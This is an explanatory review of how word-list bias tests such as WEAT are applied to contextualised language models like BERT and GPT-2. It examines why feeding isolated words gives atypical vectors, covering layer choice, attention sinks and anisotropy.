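# Measuring social bias with isolated words in contextualised language models: the unnatural-input problem and its proposed fixes

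## What does a word-list bias test measure, and why does it need one vector per word?

Word-list bias tests measure stereotyped associations in the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language software uses to represent words. Researchers fit these vectors to large bodies of human writing, and the vectors reproduce patterns in that writing, including stereotypes. A tester picks a few short word lists, such as men's names, women's names, career words and family words, and computes which lists have similar vectors. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the best-known test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), for systems that hold exactly one vector per word.

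Later language models, such as Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), compute a new vector for a word each time, based on the text they receive. To run WEAT on one of these models, a researcher has to choose what text to feed in, and many have used the word alone. The models are trained on running text, so a single word is an unusual input. The resulting vector may represent the word's meaning poorly, which would make any bias score computed from it less reliable.

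### Static embeddings and cosine similarity

The idea behind word vectors goes back to the 1950s, when linguists noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and has read similar things about spinach, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

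Two systems from the 2010s, word2vec and GloVe, learn word vectors from text. word2vec starts with a random vector for every word in its vocabulary and works through the text, moving each word's vector towards those of its neighbours and away from those of randomly drawn words. GloVe uses counts of how often words occur together across the text collection. Both produce a lookup table with one row per word, usually 50 to 1,000 numbers long. Each row is called a static embedding because it stays the same wherever the word appears.

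To compare two vectors, one can multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the products, which gives the dot product. But long vectors get large dot products more or less regardless of direction, and frequent words tend to have long vectors. The usual measure therefore divides by both lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin calculate it for three words from counts of how often each appears near *pie*, *data* and *computer*. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for *cherry*, (5, 1683, 1670) for *digital* and (5, 3982, 3325) for *information*. The cosine of *information* with *digital* is 0.996, and with *cherry* it is 0.018.

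### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and her co-authors modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories and treat slower sorting as a sign of weaker association. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity and uses four word lists. Two target sets, X and Y, contain the words under study, such as eight mathematics words (including *algebra*, *geometry* and *calculus*) and eight arts words (including *poetry*, *dance* and *sculpture*). Two attribute sets, A and B, contain the contrasting words they are compared against, such as eight male words (including *he*, *man* and *brother*) and eight female words.

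The building block is the association of one word w with the two attribute sets:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive value means that w lies nearer, on average, to the words in A. The test statistic adds these values up over each target set and takes the difference:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

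That sum grows with the length of the lists, so researchers usually report the effect size d, which swaps the sums for means and divides by the spread:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y together

With target sets of equal size, d lies between −2 and 2. It reaches either end only if all the words in X have the same association and all the words in Y share a different one. A positive d means that X leans towards A and Y towards B, and a negative d means the reverse. For WEAT effect sizes, *VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) cites the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, under which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

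Significance comes from a permutation test. If the two target sets don't differ in their associations, the labels X and Y are arbitrary, and reshuffling the target words should often give a statistic as big as the real one. So the tester goes through every way of dividing the target words into two sets Xᵢ and Yᵢ of equal size and computes:

p = share of divisions for which s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)

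Eight words a side allow 12,870 divisions. (One sentence in the 2016 text speaks of permuting the attribute words, but the formula printed there divides the targets, and later restatements do the same.)

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on ready-made GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. Male names were associated more with career words and female names more with family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The effect size was 1.06 for mathematics against arts, with male and female words as attributes, and 1.24 for science against arts. The psychological studies behind these three tests had found effect sizes of 0.72, 0.82 and 1.47 in people. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of numbers, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words and those of the human test are people.

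WEAT also has a form for one target word at a time. Wolfe and Caliskan call it the single-category WEAT, or SC-WEAT, and a version of it appears in the 2016 paper as "WEFAT".

SC-WEAT(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B together

The numerator is again s(w, A, B), but the standard deviation is now taken over the attribute words because there is only one target. Caliskan and colleagues computed this score for 50 occupation words and compared it with US labour statistics from 2015. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation. This is probably the best reason to think that association scores on static embeddings reflect something real, since the labour statistics were not used to produce the vectors.

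*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists in a set of vectors but can't prove that none does. A score near zero may only mean that the stereotype involves words that aren't on the lists.

### A small example by hand

This example uses two words per set and invented vectors with two coordinates. The target sets are X = {*algebra*, *geometry*} and Y = {*poetry*, *dance*}, and the attribute sets are A = {*he*, *man*} and B = {*she*, *woman*}.

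- *he* = (1, 0) and *man* = (0.8, −0.6)
- *she* = (0, 1) and *woman* = (−0.6, 0.8)
- *algebra* = (0.96, 0.28) and *geometry* = (0.6, 0.8)
- *poetry* = (0.28, 0.96) and *dance* = (0.8, 0.6)

All eight vectors have length 1, so each cosine is just the dot product. For *algebra* and *man* it is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × (−0.6) = 0.60. The full set looks like this:

| Target | cos with *he* | cos with *man* | cos with *she* | cos with *woman* | s(w, A, B) |
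| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *algebra* | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.280 | −0.352 | 0.816 |
| *geometry* | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.280 | −0.240 |
| *poetry* | 0.280 | −0.352 | 0.960 | 0.600 | −0.816 |
| *dance* | 0.800 | 0.280 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.240 |

In the *algebra* row, the male cosines average 0.78 and the female ones −0.036, so the association is 0.816. The mean association is (0.816 − 0.240) / 2 = 0.288 for X and −0.288 for Y. The difference between these means, 0.576, is the numerator of the effect size. Because the four associations average zero and their squares add up to 1.447, their standard deviation is √(1.447 / 4), or about 0.601. The effect size is 0.576 / 0.601, or about 0.96.

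For the denominator, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of words. Dividing by three here lowers the effect size to 0.83. With eight words a side, the same change lowers the effect size by only about 3%, but anyone comparing scores from very short lists should check which convention each study followed.

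Either figure counts as large on Cohen's scale, but the result isn't significant under the permutation test. Four targets allow six divisions into two pairs, and the real one has a test statistic of 1.152. Only the division that puts *algebra* with *dance* against *geometry* with *poetry* scores higher, at 2.112, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. This happens because *geometry* leans female and *dance* leans male in the table's invented vectors, against the stereotype, though neither shows in the set averages.

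Shorter lists make the effect size d less informative. With a single target word on each side, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the difference between the two words' associations, so d is always 2 or −2 unless the associations are equal. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) points out this problem and also shows that a tester can choose attribute lists that produce a desired result.

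The calculation uses only the eight vectors. Every formula above takes exactly one vector for each word on the lists, and none uses sentences or frequency counts. With GloVe, you get a word's vector by looking up its row.

### How a contextualised model represents a word

A static embedding has only one vector for each word, so a word with several meanings has to share that vector among them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard example of *bank*, which can appear in a sentence about withdrawing money or in one about a swimmer by a river. Caliskan and colleagues had this problem with first names such as Will, which are also ordinary English words. They measured how "name-like" each name's vector was and removed the bottom 20%.

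A contextualised model computes a word's vector from the whole text it receives, so the two uses of *bank* get different vectors. Potts's Stanford lecture slides, *Distributed word representations*, trace the input "the day broke" through BERT. BERT's software first cuts the text into tokens. It keeps common words whole and splits words outside the model's vocabulary into subword tokens; in the slides, *kitten* becomes *kit* and *ten*. The software then adds a start token in front and a separator at the end, neither of which corresponds to a word, so the three words become five tokens.

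For each token, the model looks up a starting vector, much as GloVe would, and combines it with a vector for the token's position. It then passes the results through a series of layers. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has twelve. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much each token should draw from each of the others, and the layer uses the resulting mixture to update that token's vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the first layer, the hidden state for *broke* already contains some information from *day*, whereas in "broke the vase" it would contain some from *vase*, so the two hidden states differ.

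GPT-2 works similarly to BERT, but it is trained to predict the next word and represents each token using only that token and the text before it. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words, so it uses the text on both sides.

A word can quickly accumulate many candidate vectors. BERT-base returns 13 sets of hidden states, one from the embedding stage and one from each layer, with 768 numbers per token. *Kitten* has two tokens, so a single sentence yields 26 vectors for it, and a thousand sentences yield 26,000. These vectors also differ substantially between sentences. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that a single fixed vector could account for, on average, less than 5% of the variation in a word's hidden states across sentences, in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier contextualised model.

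Despite that figure, a single vector can still be a decent record of what a word means in general, though it loses most of what varies from sentence to sentence. The same study reduced each word's hidden states to one vector, the main direction in which they vary, and found that vectors made this way from the lower layers beat GloVe on many standard tests of word meaning. WEAT needs only the general meaning, so the difficulty is getting a good vector.

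### What an analyst has to decide before WEAT can run

Caliskan and colleagues chose ready-made GloVe vectors partly because this "minimizes the choices available to us". Researchers testing a contextualised model have to make such choices again, and the WEAT formulas don't specify any of them.

The first choice is the input text, because a model produces hidden states only when it is given some. *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) describes two options: feed in the word alone, or sample many real sentences that contain it and combine the results. A compromise is to put each word into a short neutral sentence such as "This is *word*", as in the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) from *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). Some recent work uses longer texts instead of single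 words. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies WEAT to 40 job postings, half with assertive and half with communal wording, using two current models that turn a whole text into one vector. The effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45, with the communal postings closer to the female attribute words. According to *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), nobody had systematically tested how a leading space or a short prompt affects the word vectors from such models.

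Researchers must also choose which layer to take each word's vector from. Bommasani and colleagues found that the bias score from a given measure varies a great deal between layers of the same model. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) feeds BERT each word between the start token and the separator, runs WEAT separately on every layer and reports the average effect size. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) trains simple classifiers to detect bias instead of using WEAT, but it also has to choose a layer, for models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. It samples layers at a quarter, a half, three quarters and the full depth, and uses the middle one unless it states otherwise.

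Within a layer, the analyst still has to pick a token or a rule for merging several. If a word is split into pieces, the analyst can use the first piece, the last piece, or a combination of all of them, taking either the average or the largest value in each coordinate. Findings differ on which works best. Bommasani and colleagues found that averaging the pieces agreed best with human judgements of word similarity across the models they tried. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the last piece did better than the average in GPT-2. Their result is plausible because the hidden state of a first piece in GPT-2 can't contain anything from the pieces after it. For whole sentences in the more recent Llama models, *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports that its bias detector worked best with an average over tokens. Another option is to ignore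 the word's own tokens and use the start token's vector, as SEAT does with BERT.

WEAT measures the similarity between word vectors by their cosine. But hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, which raises the cosine between any two of them. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) lists this among the reasons to distrust cosine on contextualised models. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors first, or rescaling them so that they spread evenly in all directions.

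In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested whether such decisions matter in practice by comparing six methods that earlier bias studies had used to extract a word's vector. Some methods used the word alone, and others put it in a neutral sentence. They took the vector from the start token, the word's first piece or an average of its pieces, and one method averaged over the first four layers. The researchers drew 20 random subsets of ten professions from each of two lists, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, and scored them for gender bias under each method. If all six methods measured the same thing, they should have ranked the subsets in roughly the same order. But scores from the start token correlated only weakly with scores from the word's own tokens, and the two start-token methods, with and without a neutral sentence,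 didn't agree well either.

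## What is the unnatural-input problem, and how much does it matter?

The quickest way to get one vector per word out of BERT or GPT-2 is to feed in the word alone. Bommasani and colleagues (2020) objected that a bare word is an "unnatural input" that the model "likely never encountered" in training. Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, say that training texts are usually at least 512 tokens long. The model therefore learns to compute useful vectors for a word like *nurse* within a paragraph, but training probably does little to improve the vector for *nurse* on its own.

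This is an inference from how developers train the models. Bommasani and colleagues didn't count the one-word texts in any training set, and a large collection may well contain some. But researchers can test the objection. If it is right, vectors from bare words should capture meaning less well than vectors from words in sentences.

### Three kinds of word vector

Researchers have mostly compared three ways of getting the vector. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, write them as formulas, in which h(w, c) is the hidden state of word w at a given layer when the surrounding text is c:

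- isolated-word vector = h(w, nothing)
- template vector = h(w, t), where t is one fixed sentence with a slot for the word
- context-averaged vector = [h(w, s₁) + h(w, s₂) + … + h(w, s₅₀)] / 50, where s₁ to s₅₀ are real sentences containing the word

Their template is "What is the meaning of the word *word*?", and their real sentences come from C4, a large collection of web text. They chose the number 50, and other studies use more or fewer. If a word has several tokens, they average the tokens' hidden states first.

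Researchers name these vectors inconsistently. Bommasani and colleagues call the isolated-word vector "Decontextualized" and the context-averaged one "Aggregated". Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, a study of bias in news articles, averaged over contexts but called the results "decontextualized", presumably because averaging reduces the influence of any one context. They also discuss the "unnatural-input problem" and use "decontextualized" for the vectors that remedy it, whereas Bommasani and colleagues use the word for the vectors that have it. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, used the labels ISO (isolated) and AOC (average over context) instead.

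| Vector | Bommasani and colleagues | Vulić and colleagues | Spliethöver and colleagues | Tikhomirova and Wulff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated-word | Decontextualized | ISO | Fine-Tuned (from a BERT trained further on news) | isolated |
| Template | not tested | not tested | not tested | template |
| Context-averaged | Aggregated | AOC | Decontextualized | averaged |

The older sense of "decontextualized" is still in use. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) uses the word for vectors obtained by feeding single words to models such as LLaMA3-8B. Anyone who comes across the term therefore has to check what the researchers fed in.

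### Similarity and translation tests

Bommasani and colleagues tested the vectors on word similarity. In such a test, people rate how alike two words are, the researcher computes the cosine between the two words' vectors, and the score is the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines. A score of 1 means the ratings and the cosines give the same ordering of word pairs. The four datasets contain 4,917 pairs made from 2,005 different words.

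Context-averaged vectors beat isolated-word vectors on all four datasets, for every model in the study, by what the paper calls a "substantial margin". With a total of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for the 2,005 words, the averaged BERT-base vectors scored between 0.35 and 0.70 and beat GloVe on every dataset. The isolated-word scores appear only as curves on a chart, so the exact margin is unknown. Gupta and Jaggi later wrote that isolated-word vectors do "dismally" on such tests, but they were describing the 2020 result and didn't repeat the test.

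Exact numbers from Vulić and colleagues make the problem look smaller in some places and larger in others. They ran five kinds of test on a separate BERT model for each of six languages. In one test, they used 5,000 known translations to align the word vectors of two languages, then looked up the translations of another 2,000 words by finding the nearest vectors. The score is the mean of 1/rank, so a correct translation counts as 1 if it ranks first and 0.5 if it ranks second.

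Across ten language pairs, the best average was 0.401 for isolated words and 0.410 for words averaged over 100 sentences. On another test, in which a classifier had to tell synonyms, antonyms and other relations apart in English, the scores were 0.718 and 0.721, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Vulić and colleagues write that isolated words could not match averaged ones, but their full tables contain exceptions, which they don't explain. For all four language pairs that include Russian, the best isolated-word score was higher (0.488 against 0.461 for English and Russian, with ten sentences per word).

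It would be a mistake to conclude that the input hardly matters. The close scores come from vectors averaged over many layers, starting with the embedding stage, where the surrounding words have not yet had any effect. A bare word and a word in a sentence are bound to look similar there. The last layer gives a very different result:

| Language pair | Last layer, isolated | Last layer, 100 sentences | All layers, isolated | All layers, 100 sentences |
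| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | 0.104 | 0.287 | 0.446 | 0.542 |
| English–Finnish | 0.054 | 0.192 | 0.471 | 0.500 |
| German–Finnish | 0.077 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.401 |

In the last layer, isolated words score roughly a third as well as averaged ones. Averaging over all layers removes much of the gap, and nearly all of it for German and Finnish. How much isolated words lower the score therefore depends heavily on which layers are used, so it makes sense to choose the input and the layers together.

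The gap also depends on the model. Vulić and colleagues repeated the translation test with multilingual BERT, a single model for 104 languages. With all layers averaged, its isolated-word vectors scored 0.217 and its vectors from ten sentences scored 0.277. The single-language models scored 0.396 and 0.402 in the same two conditions. This may be because the single-language models store more of a word's meaning in a form that doesn't need context.

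### Looking up facts

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, used isolated-word vectors to test factual knowledge rather than bias. The usual test gives BERT a sentence with a gap, such as "Paris is the capital of ___", and checks which candidate gets the highest probability. BERT picked the right candidate 39.6% of the time, averaged over 41 relations. The researchers then fed BERT the subject (*Paris*) and each candidate (*France*, *Italy* and so on) separately, without context, and chose the candidate whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the subject's.

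Accuracy was significantly lower at every layer, and the first two layers were the most accurate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second method never specifies the relation. The input *Paris* alone doesn't show whether the question is about capitals or rivers. But fastText, which produces static embeddings, has the same disadvantage in this set-up, and it reached 41.2%.

Some of the poor result for isolated-word vectors may come from averaging the pieces of split names. The fastText vectors had a vocabulary of a million tokens, whereas BERT has about 30,000 and must build many names out of pieces. When Dufter and colleagues gave fastText BERT's vocabulary, its accuracy fell to 26.9%, not far above the 22.0% from always guessing the most common answer. The researchers suggested taking vectors from real sentences instead but left that for later work, so the experiment doesn't show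 how much of the lost accuracy this would recover.

### Ten models and 58 word properties

Most of this evidence is about BERT and its contemporaries, which are now several years old. Tikhomirova and Wulff tested whether the problem persists in newer and much larger models. Five of their ten models are encoders, like BERT: BERT Large, RoBERTa Large, DeBERTa-v3 Large, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3. The other five are decoders, like GPT-2: Mistral-24B, Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B.

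They chose 58 word properties from a larger database. Most come from studies with human participants. Some are ratings, such as how pleasant a word is, how concrete it is or how strongly people associate what it refers to with smell. Others include the age at which people learn the word, how fast they recognise it and how often it occurs in various text collections. They then picked 9,966 words with good coverage across all 58 properties.

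They trained a linear probe for every combination of property, model, layer and kind of vector. The probe predicts the property from a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting quirks of its training words. In each round, they drew 4,000 words at random, split them into five parts, and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four. They averaged the 50 scores that ten rounds gave for each combination.

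The score is R², the share of the variation in a property that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and on unseen words it can fall below 0. Because a probe can also pick up patterns that have nothing to do with the property, Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the values among the words, trained the probes again and subtracted the result:

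selectivity = R² on the real values − R² on the shuffled values

Adding context, from either a template or real sentences, raised the median selectivity by 0.112, and all 58 properties improved. The differences between kinds of vector were about as large as the differences between models, so a researcher who compared two models using different inputs could easily mistake an effect of the input for a difference between the models.

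The shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, and subtracting a negative number raises the selectivity, so a kind of vector could score higher just because its probes did worse on shuffled values. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because plain R² rose by 0.106, almost as much as selectivity did.

Layer choice also mattered here. Probes on words in context kept 80–90% of their best selectivity across much of the network. For isolated words, selectivity peaked more sharply and in later layers, even though the first layers had done best in the fact-retrieval test. The last layer was never the best for any combination of model and property. These results do not establish a safe default layer for isolated words.

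Tikhomirova and Wulff caution that when a score is low, the isolated-word vector may still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. This does little to reassure users of WEAT, because cosine similarity is also a simple measure and has no training step that could find information stored in a complicated way.

Two of the ten models, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, might handle isolated words better than the others because they are text-embedding models for search, and people often search with a single keyword. Tikhomirova and Wulff report that context helped in all ten models, but they don't give the size of the gain for each, and the charts in their appendix compare each layer only with the same model's best layer. The study therefore doesn't show whether training for search reduces the problem.

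*One Word Is Not Enough* gives some reason to doubt that it does so reliably. It tested eight ways of formatting a word on seven text-embedding models and found the effects "highly model-dependent". It also notes that models trained on longer texts often handle single-keyword searches badly. Anyone who wants to run a word-list test on such a model should probably check that model directly.

### Emotion words and the step to bias

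Isolated-word vectors lose some kinds of meaning more than others. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied valence (how pleasant something is) and arousal (how stirring it is), two properties psychologists use to describe emotion. Working mainly with Llama 3.1-8B, they found a direction for each in the model's hidden states. They fed in 44,728 English words without context, measured how far each word's vector lay along the two directions, and compared the results with human ratings.

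The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, each at its best layer. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation explained, about half for valence and 5% for arousal. Sun and colleagues say the difference arises because arousal depends on the situation, which a bare word doesn't supply. *Surprise*, for example, could refer to a birthday party or a burglary.

That is plausible, but the low correlation may also come from the arousal direction itself. Sun and colleagues fitted both directions using only 27 emotion labels and the model's own ratings of them. When they used human ratings instead, the valence direction hardly changed (the cosine between the two versions stayed above 0.90 at every layer), but for arousal they reported only that the cosine stayed above 0.65. A less stable direction would lower the correlation whatever the input. They also didn't measure the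 same words in sentences, so we don't know how far context would raise the correlation of 0.23.

The valence result matters for bias testing because many WEATs use pleasant and unpleasant words as their attribute sets. Spliethöver and colleagues list two common ones, which compare African-American with European-American names and Christian with Islamic terms. If a bare word's vector still contains a fair amount of valence, those tests may be measuring a real signal. That argument doesn't apply to gender, which isn't among the 58 properties that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested.

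These experiments all measure how well a vector represents a word's meaning, and none compares bias scores from isolated words with scores from words in context. Bommasani and colleagues did run bias tests, but only on context-averaged vectors, with 20 sentences per word. A worse vector for *nurse* can make a bias score too high or too low, depending on whether the error moves *nurse* towards the male words or the female ones, and on what happens to the other words on the lists.

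## Why does a word on its own get an atypical vector?

When a model receives only the word *nurse*, attention, the mechanism that normally brings in information from the rest of the text, still runs but has almost nothing to combine the word with. In BERT, it mixes the word with two special tokens. GPT-2 has no other tokens to mix in, and the word is also in the first position of the text, where models compute a very unusual hidden state.

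### Attention over one word

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, write out the calculation. Each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. A head multiplies every token's current vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query q, a key k and a value v. Token i then receives a weighted mixture of the values:

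output for token i = W × [sum over j of weight(i, j) × vⱼ]

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / [sum over m of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)]

Here d is the number of coordinates in a query, W is another learned matrix, and the sums run over every token that token i can attend to. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer adds the output to the token's vector and passes the result through a feed-forward network. This network processes each token separately, so tokens can affect one another only through attention.

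BERT's software turns the input *nurse* into three tokens: the start token, *nurse* and the separator. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scores inside the exponentials in one head are 2 for the start token, 1 for *nurse* and 3 for the separator. The exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 20.1, so the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and 91% of the mixture comes from the two special tokens. A real head may give the word a larger share. But in the first layer the special tokens supply the same two values to *nurse*, *engineer* and every other one-token word. In later layers they carry some information about the word, but the input contains no other text they could draw on. In "the nurse checked his blood pressure", part of the mixture would come from *checked* and *blood*.

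The shared values probably make isolated words more alike in BERT. The size of this effect depends on the trained weights, so it can't be calculated from the formula alone.

In GPT-2, *nurse* on its own has no special tokens around it unless the researcher adds them. If it is a single token, there is only one score s, and its weight is exp(s) / exp(s) = 1 whatever s is. The query and the key therefore have no effect, and the head's output is W × v, a fixed transformation of the word's own vector. This happens in every head of every layer. One could run GPT-2 once for each token in its vocabulary and store the hidden states in a table, so in that sense an isolated-word vector from GPT-2 is a static embedding. It differs from GloVe's vector for *nurse*, which draws on every context in which the word occurred, because GPT-2 computes it without any context.

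### Nothing after the first token can change it

GPT-2 and other decoders use causal masking, which means that a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In the text "nurse wanted for night shifts", *nurse* comes first, so it can attend only to itself. Its output from the first layer is therefore the same as if the other words weren't there. The same is true of every later layer, because each one receives an unchanged vector for *nurse* and applies the same mask.

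A one-token word fed in alone therefore has the same hidden states as it would at the start of any text, if the software splits it into the same token and puts nothing before it. Adding words after it can't improve its vector, although it could in BERT.

Because GPT-2 is a decoder with causal masking, its vector at the token *nurse* doesn't depend on any text that follows, so the shortness of the input can't make the vector odd. The token's position could, since few texts begin with a lower-case *nurse*, and when a training text fills GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens, only one of those tokens comes first. Causal masking also means that findings about first tokens in ordinary text apply to one-token words fed in alone.

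### How models treat the first token

Yona and colleagues studied first tokens mainly in LLaMA-2, a decoder from Meta. They found that the first attention layer maps first tokens and later tokens to separate regions of the vector space. One neuron (a single unit of the feed-forward network) separates the two groups perfectly. Judging from the formula, the layer can probably separate them because the first token is the only one whose attention output is certain to be its own value alone.

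A few neurons in an early layer then respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the first token's hidden state. When the researchers set those neurons to zero, the state became much shorter. They report similar patterns in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral. In later layers, the lengthened state draws a large share of the attention from later tokens, whatever the first token means, so researchers call it an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no other token has anything useful to contribute, the head can put the surplus weight on the sink.

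LLaMA-2's software normally puts a start token in front, so the sink is usually that token. Studying what happens to an ordinary word in first position requires a model without a start token, such as Qwen3-4B, which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. Before layer 7, the first token's hidden state was about as long as the others. At layer 7 it grew by a factor of several hundred, and it stayed long because each layer adds its output to what is already there. Researchers call such large values massive activations. Shi and colleagues attribute the jump to the layer's feed-forward network and the normalisation step just before it, which together amplify the first token along a small number of coordinates. From that layer on, the first token's state pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

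If *nurse* and *engineer* behave like those first tokens, their isolated-word vectors in Qwen3-4B are almost parallel from layer 7 on. Shi and colleagues didn't test isolated words, and their result is informative about a word list only if the texts they compared began with different tokens. Because of causal masking, texts with the same first token have identical first-token states. The main text of the paper describes the inputs only as coming from different tasks.

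The model needs this state, though apparently not as a record of the first word's meaning. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues zeroed the first token's input to attention in the later layers. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, fell from 53.8% to 27.7%, close to guessing. Zeroing only a tenth of the coordinates raised accuracy slightly, to 54.3%. Shi and colleagues interpret the state as a fixed reference point that other tokens are compared with, which is useful as long as it isn't too rigid.

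The layer at which an attention sink forms can vary between prompts, even in the same model. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, looked for sinks in several current models, including Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They counted a sink as formed once at least half of a layer's heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, averaged over the tokens from the seventeenth onwards. In Qwen3, ten prompts formed a sink at layer 3 and forty at layer 7, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups. A one-word input can't have a sink by this definition because it has no later tokens, but its hidden state is the same one that would become a sink if text followed. A tester should therefore check the length of that state directly instead of relying on a published layer number for attention.

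### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Hidden states point in similar directions even for words in the middle of a text. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* measured this by drawing random word occurrences from sentences and averaging the cosines between their vectors. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's vectors were also similar in direction, more so in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

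According to Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, a handful of coordinates cause most of this. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate what each one contributes:

contribution of coordinate i to cos(u, v) = (uᵢ × vᵢ) / (|u| × |v|)

For random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles, the average cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In two layers of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%. Static embeddings had average cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.13, and no coordinate accounted for much more than a tenth.

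An invented example shows the effect of such a dominant dimension. If *nurse* is (1, 0), *engineer* (0, 1) and *doctor* (0.8, 0.6), the cosine of *nurse* is 0 with *engineer* and 0.8 with *doctor*. Adding a third coordinate of 10 to all three words changes these cosines to 0.990 and 0.998. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.008, but *doctor* is still closer to *nurse*. If the third coordinate of *doctor* is 2 instead of 10, its cosine with *nurse* drops to 0.926, and *engineer* becomes the closer word. A large coordinate therefore brings the cosines closer together without reordering them when it is the same for every word, but can change their order when it varies.

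Timkey and van Schijndel tested which of these happens by removing the coordinates that contributed most to the cosines, recalculating the cosines, and measuring how much of the variation in the original ones the new ones explained. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82% of the variation after one coordinate was removed and 23% after three. In BERT's second-to-last layer, removing one coordinate reduced this to 5%. For word2vec, it stayed above 98% even after five were removed. In the later layers of GPT-2 and BERT, then, the cosine between two hidden states largely compares a few coordinates.

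Those numbers don't seem to have much to do with meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel found that they respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. They also found that setting them to zero in GPT-2's last layer hardly changed the model's predictions. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

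This is probably the best evidence about isolated words in GPT-2, even though the inputs were 128-token stretches of random articles. Because of causal masking, the state of each opening token is the same as GPT-2 would compute for that token alone. Timkey and van Schijndel don't say whether they put a start token in front. GPT-2's software doesn't add one by default, and with one, the first-position cosine would have been exactly 1 simply because every input began with the same token.

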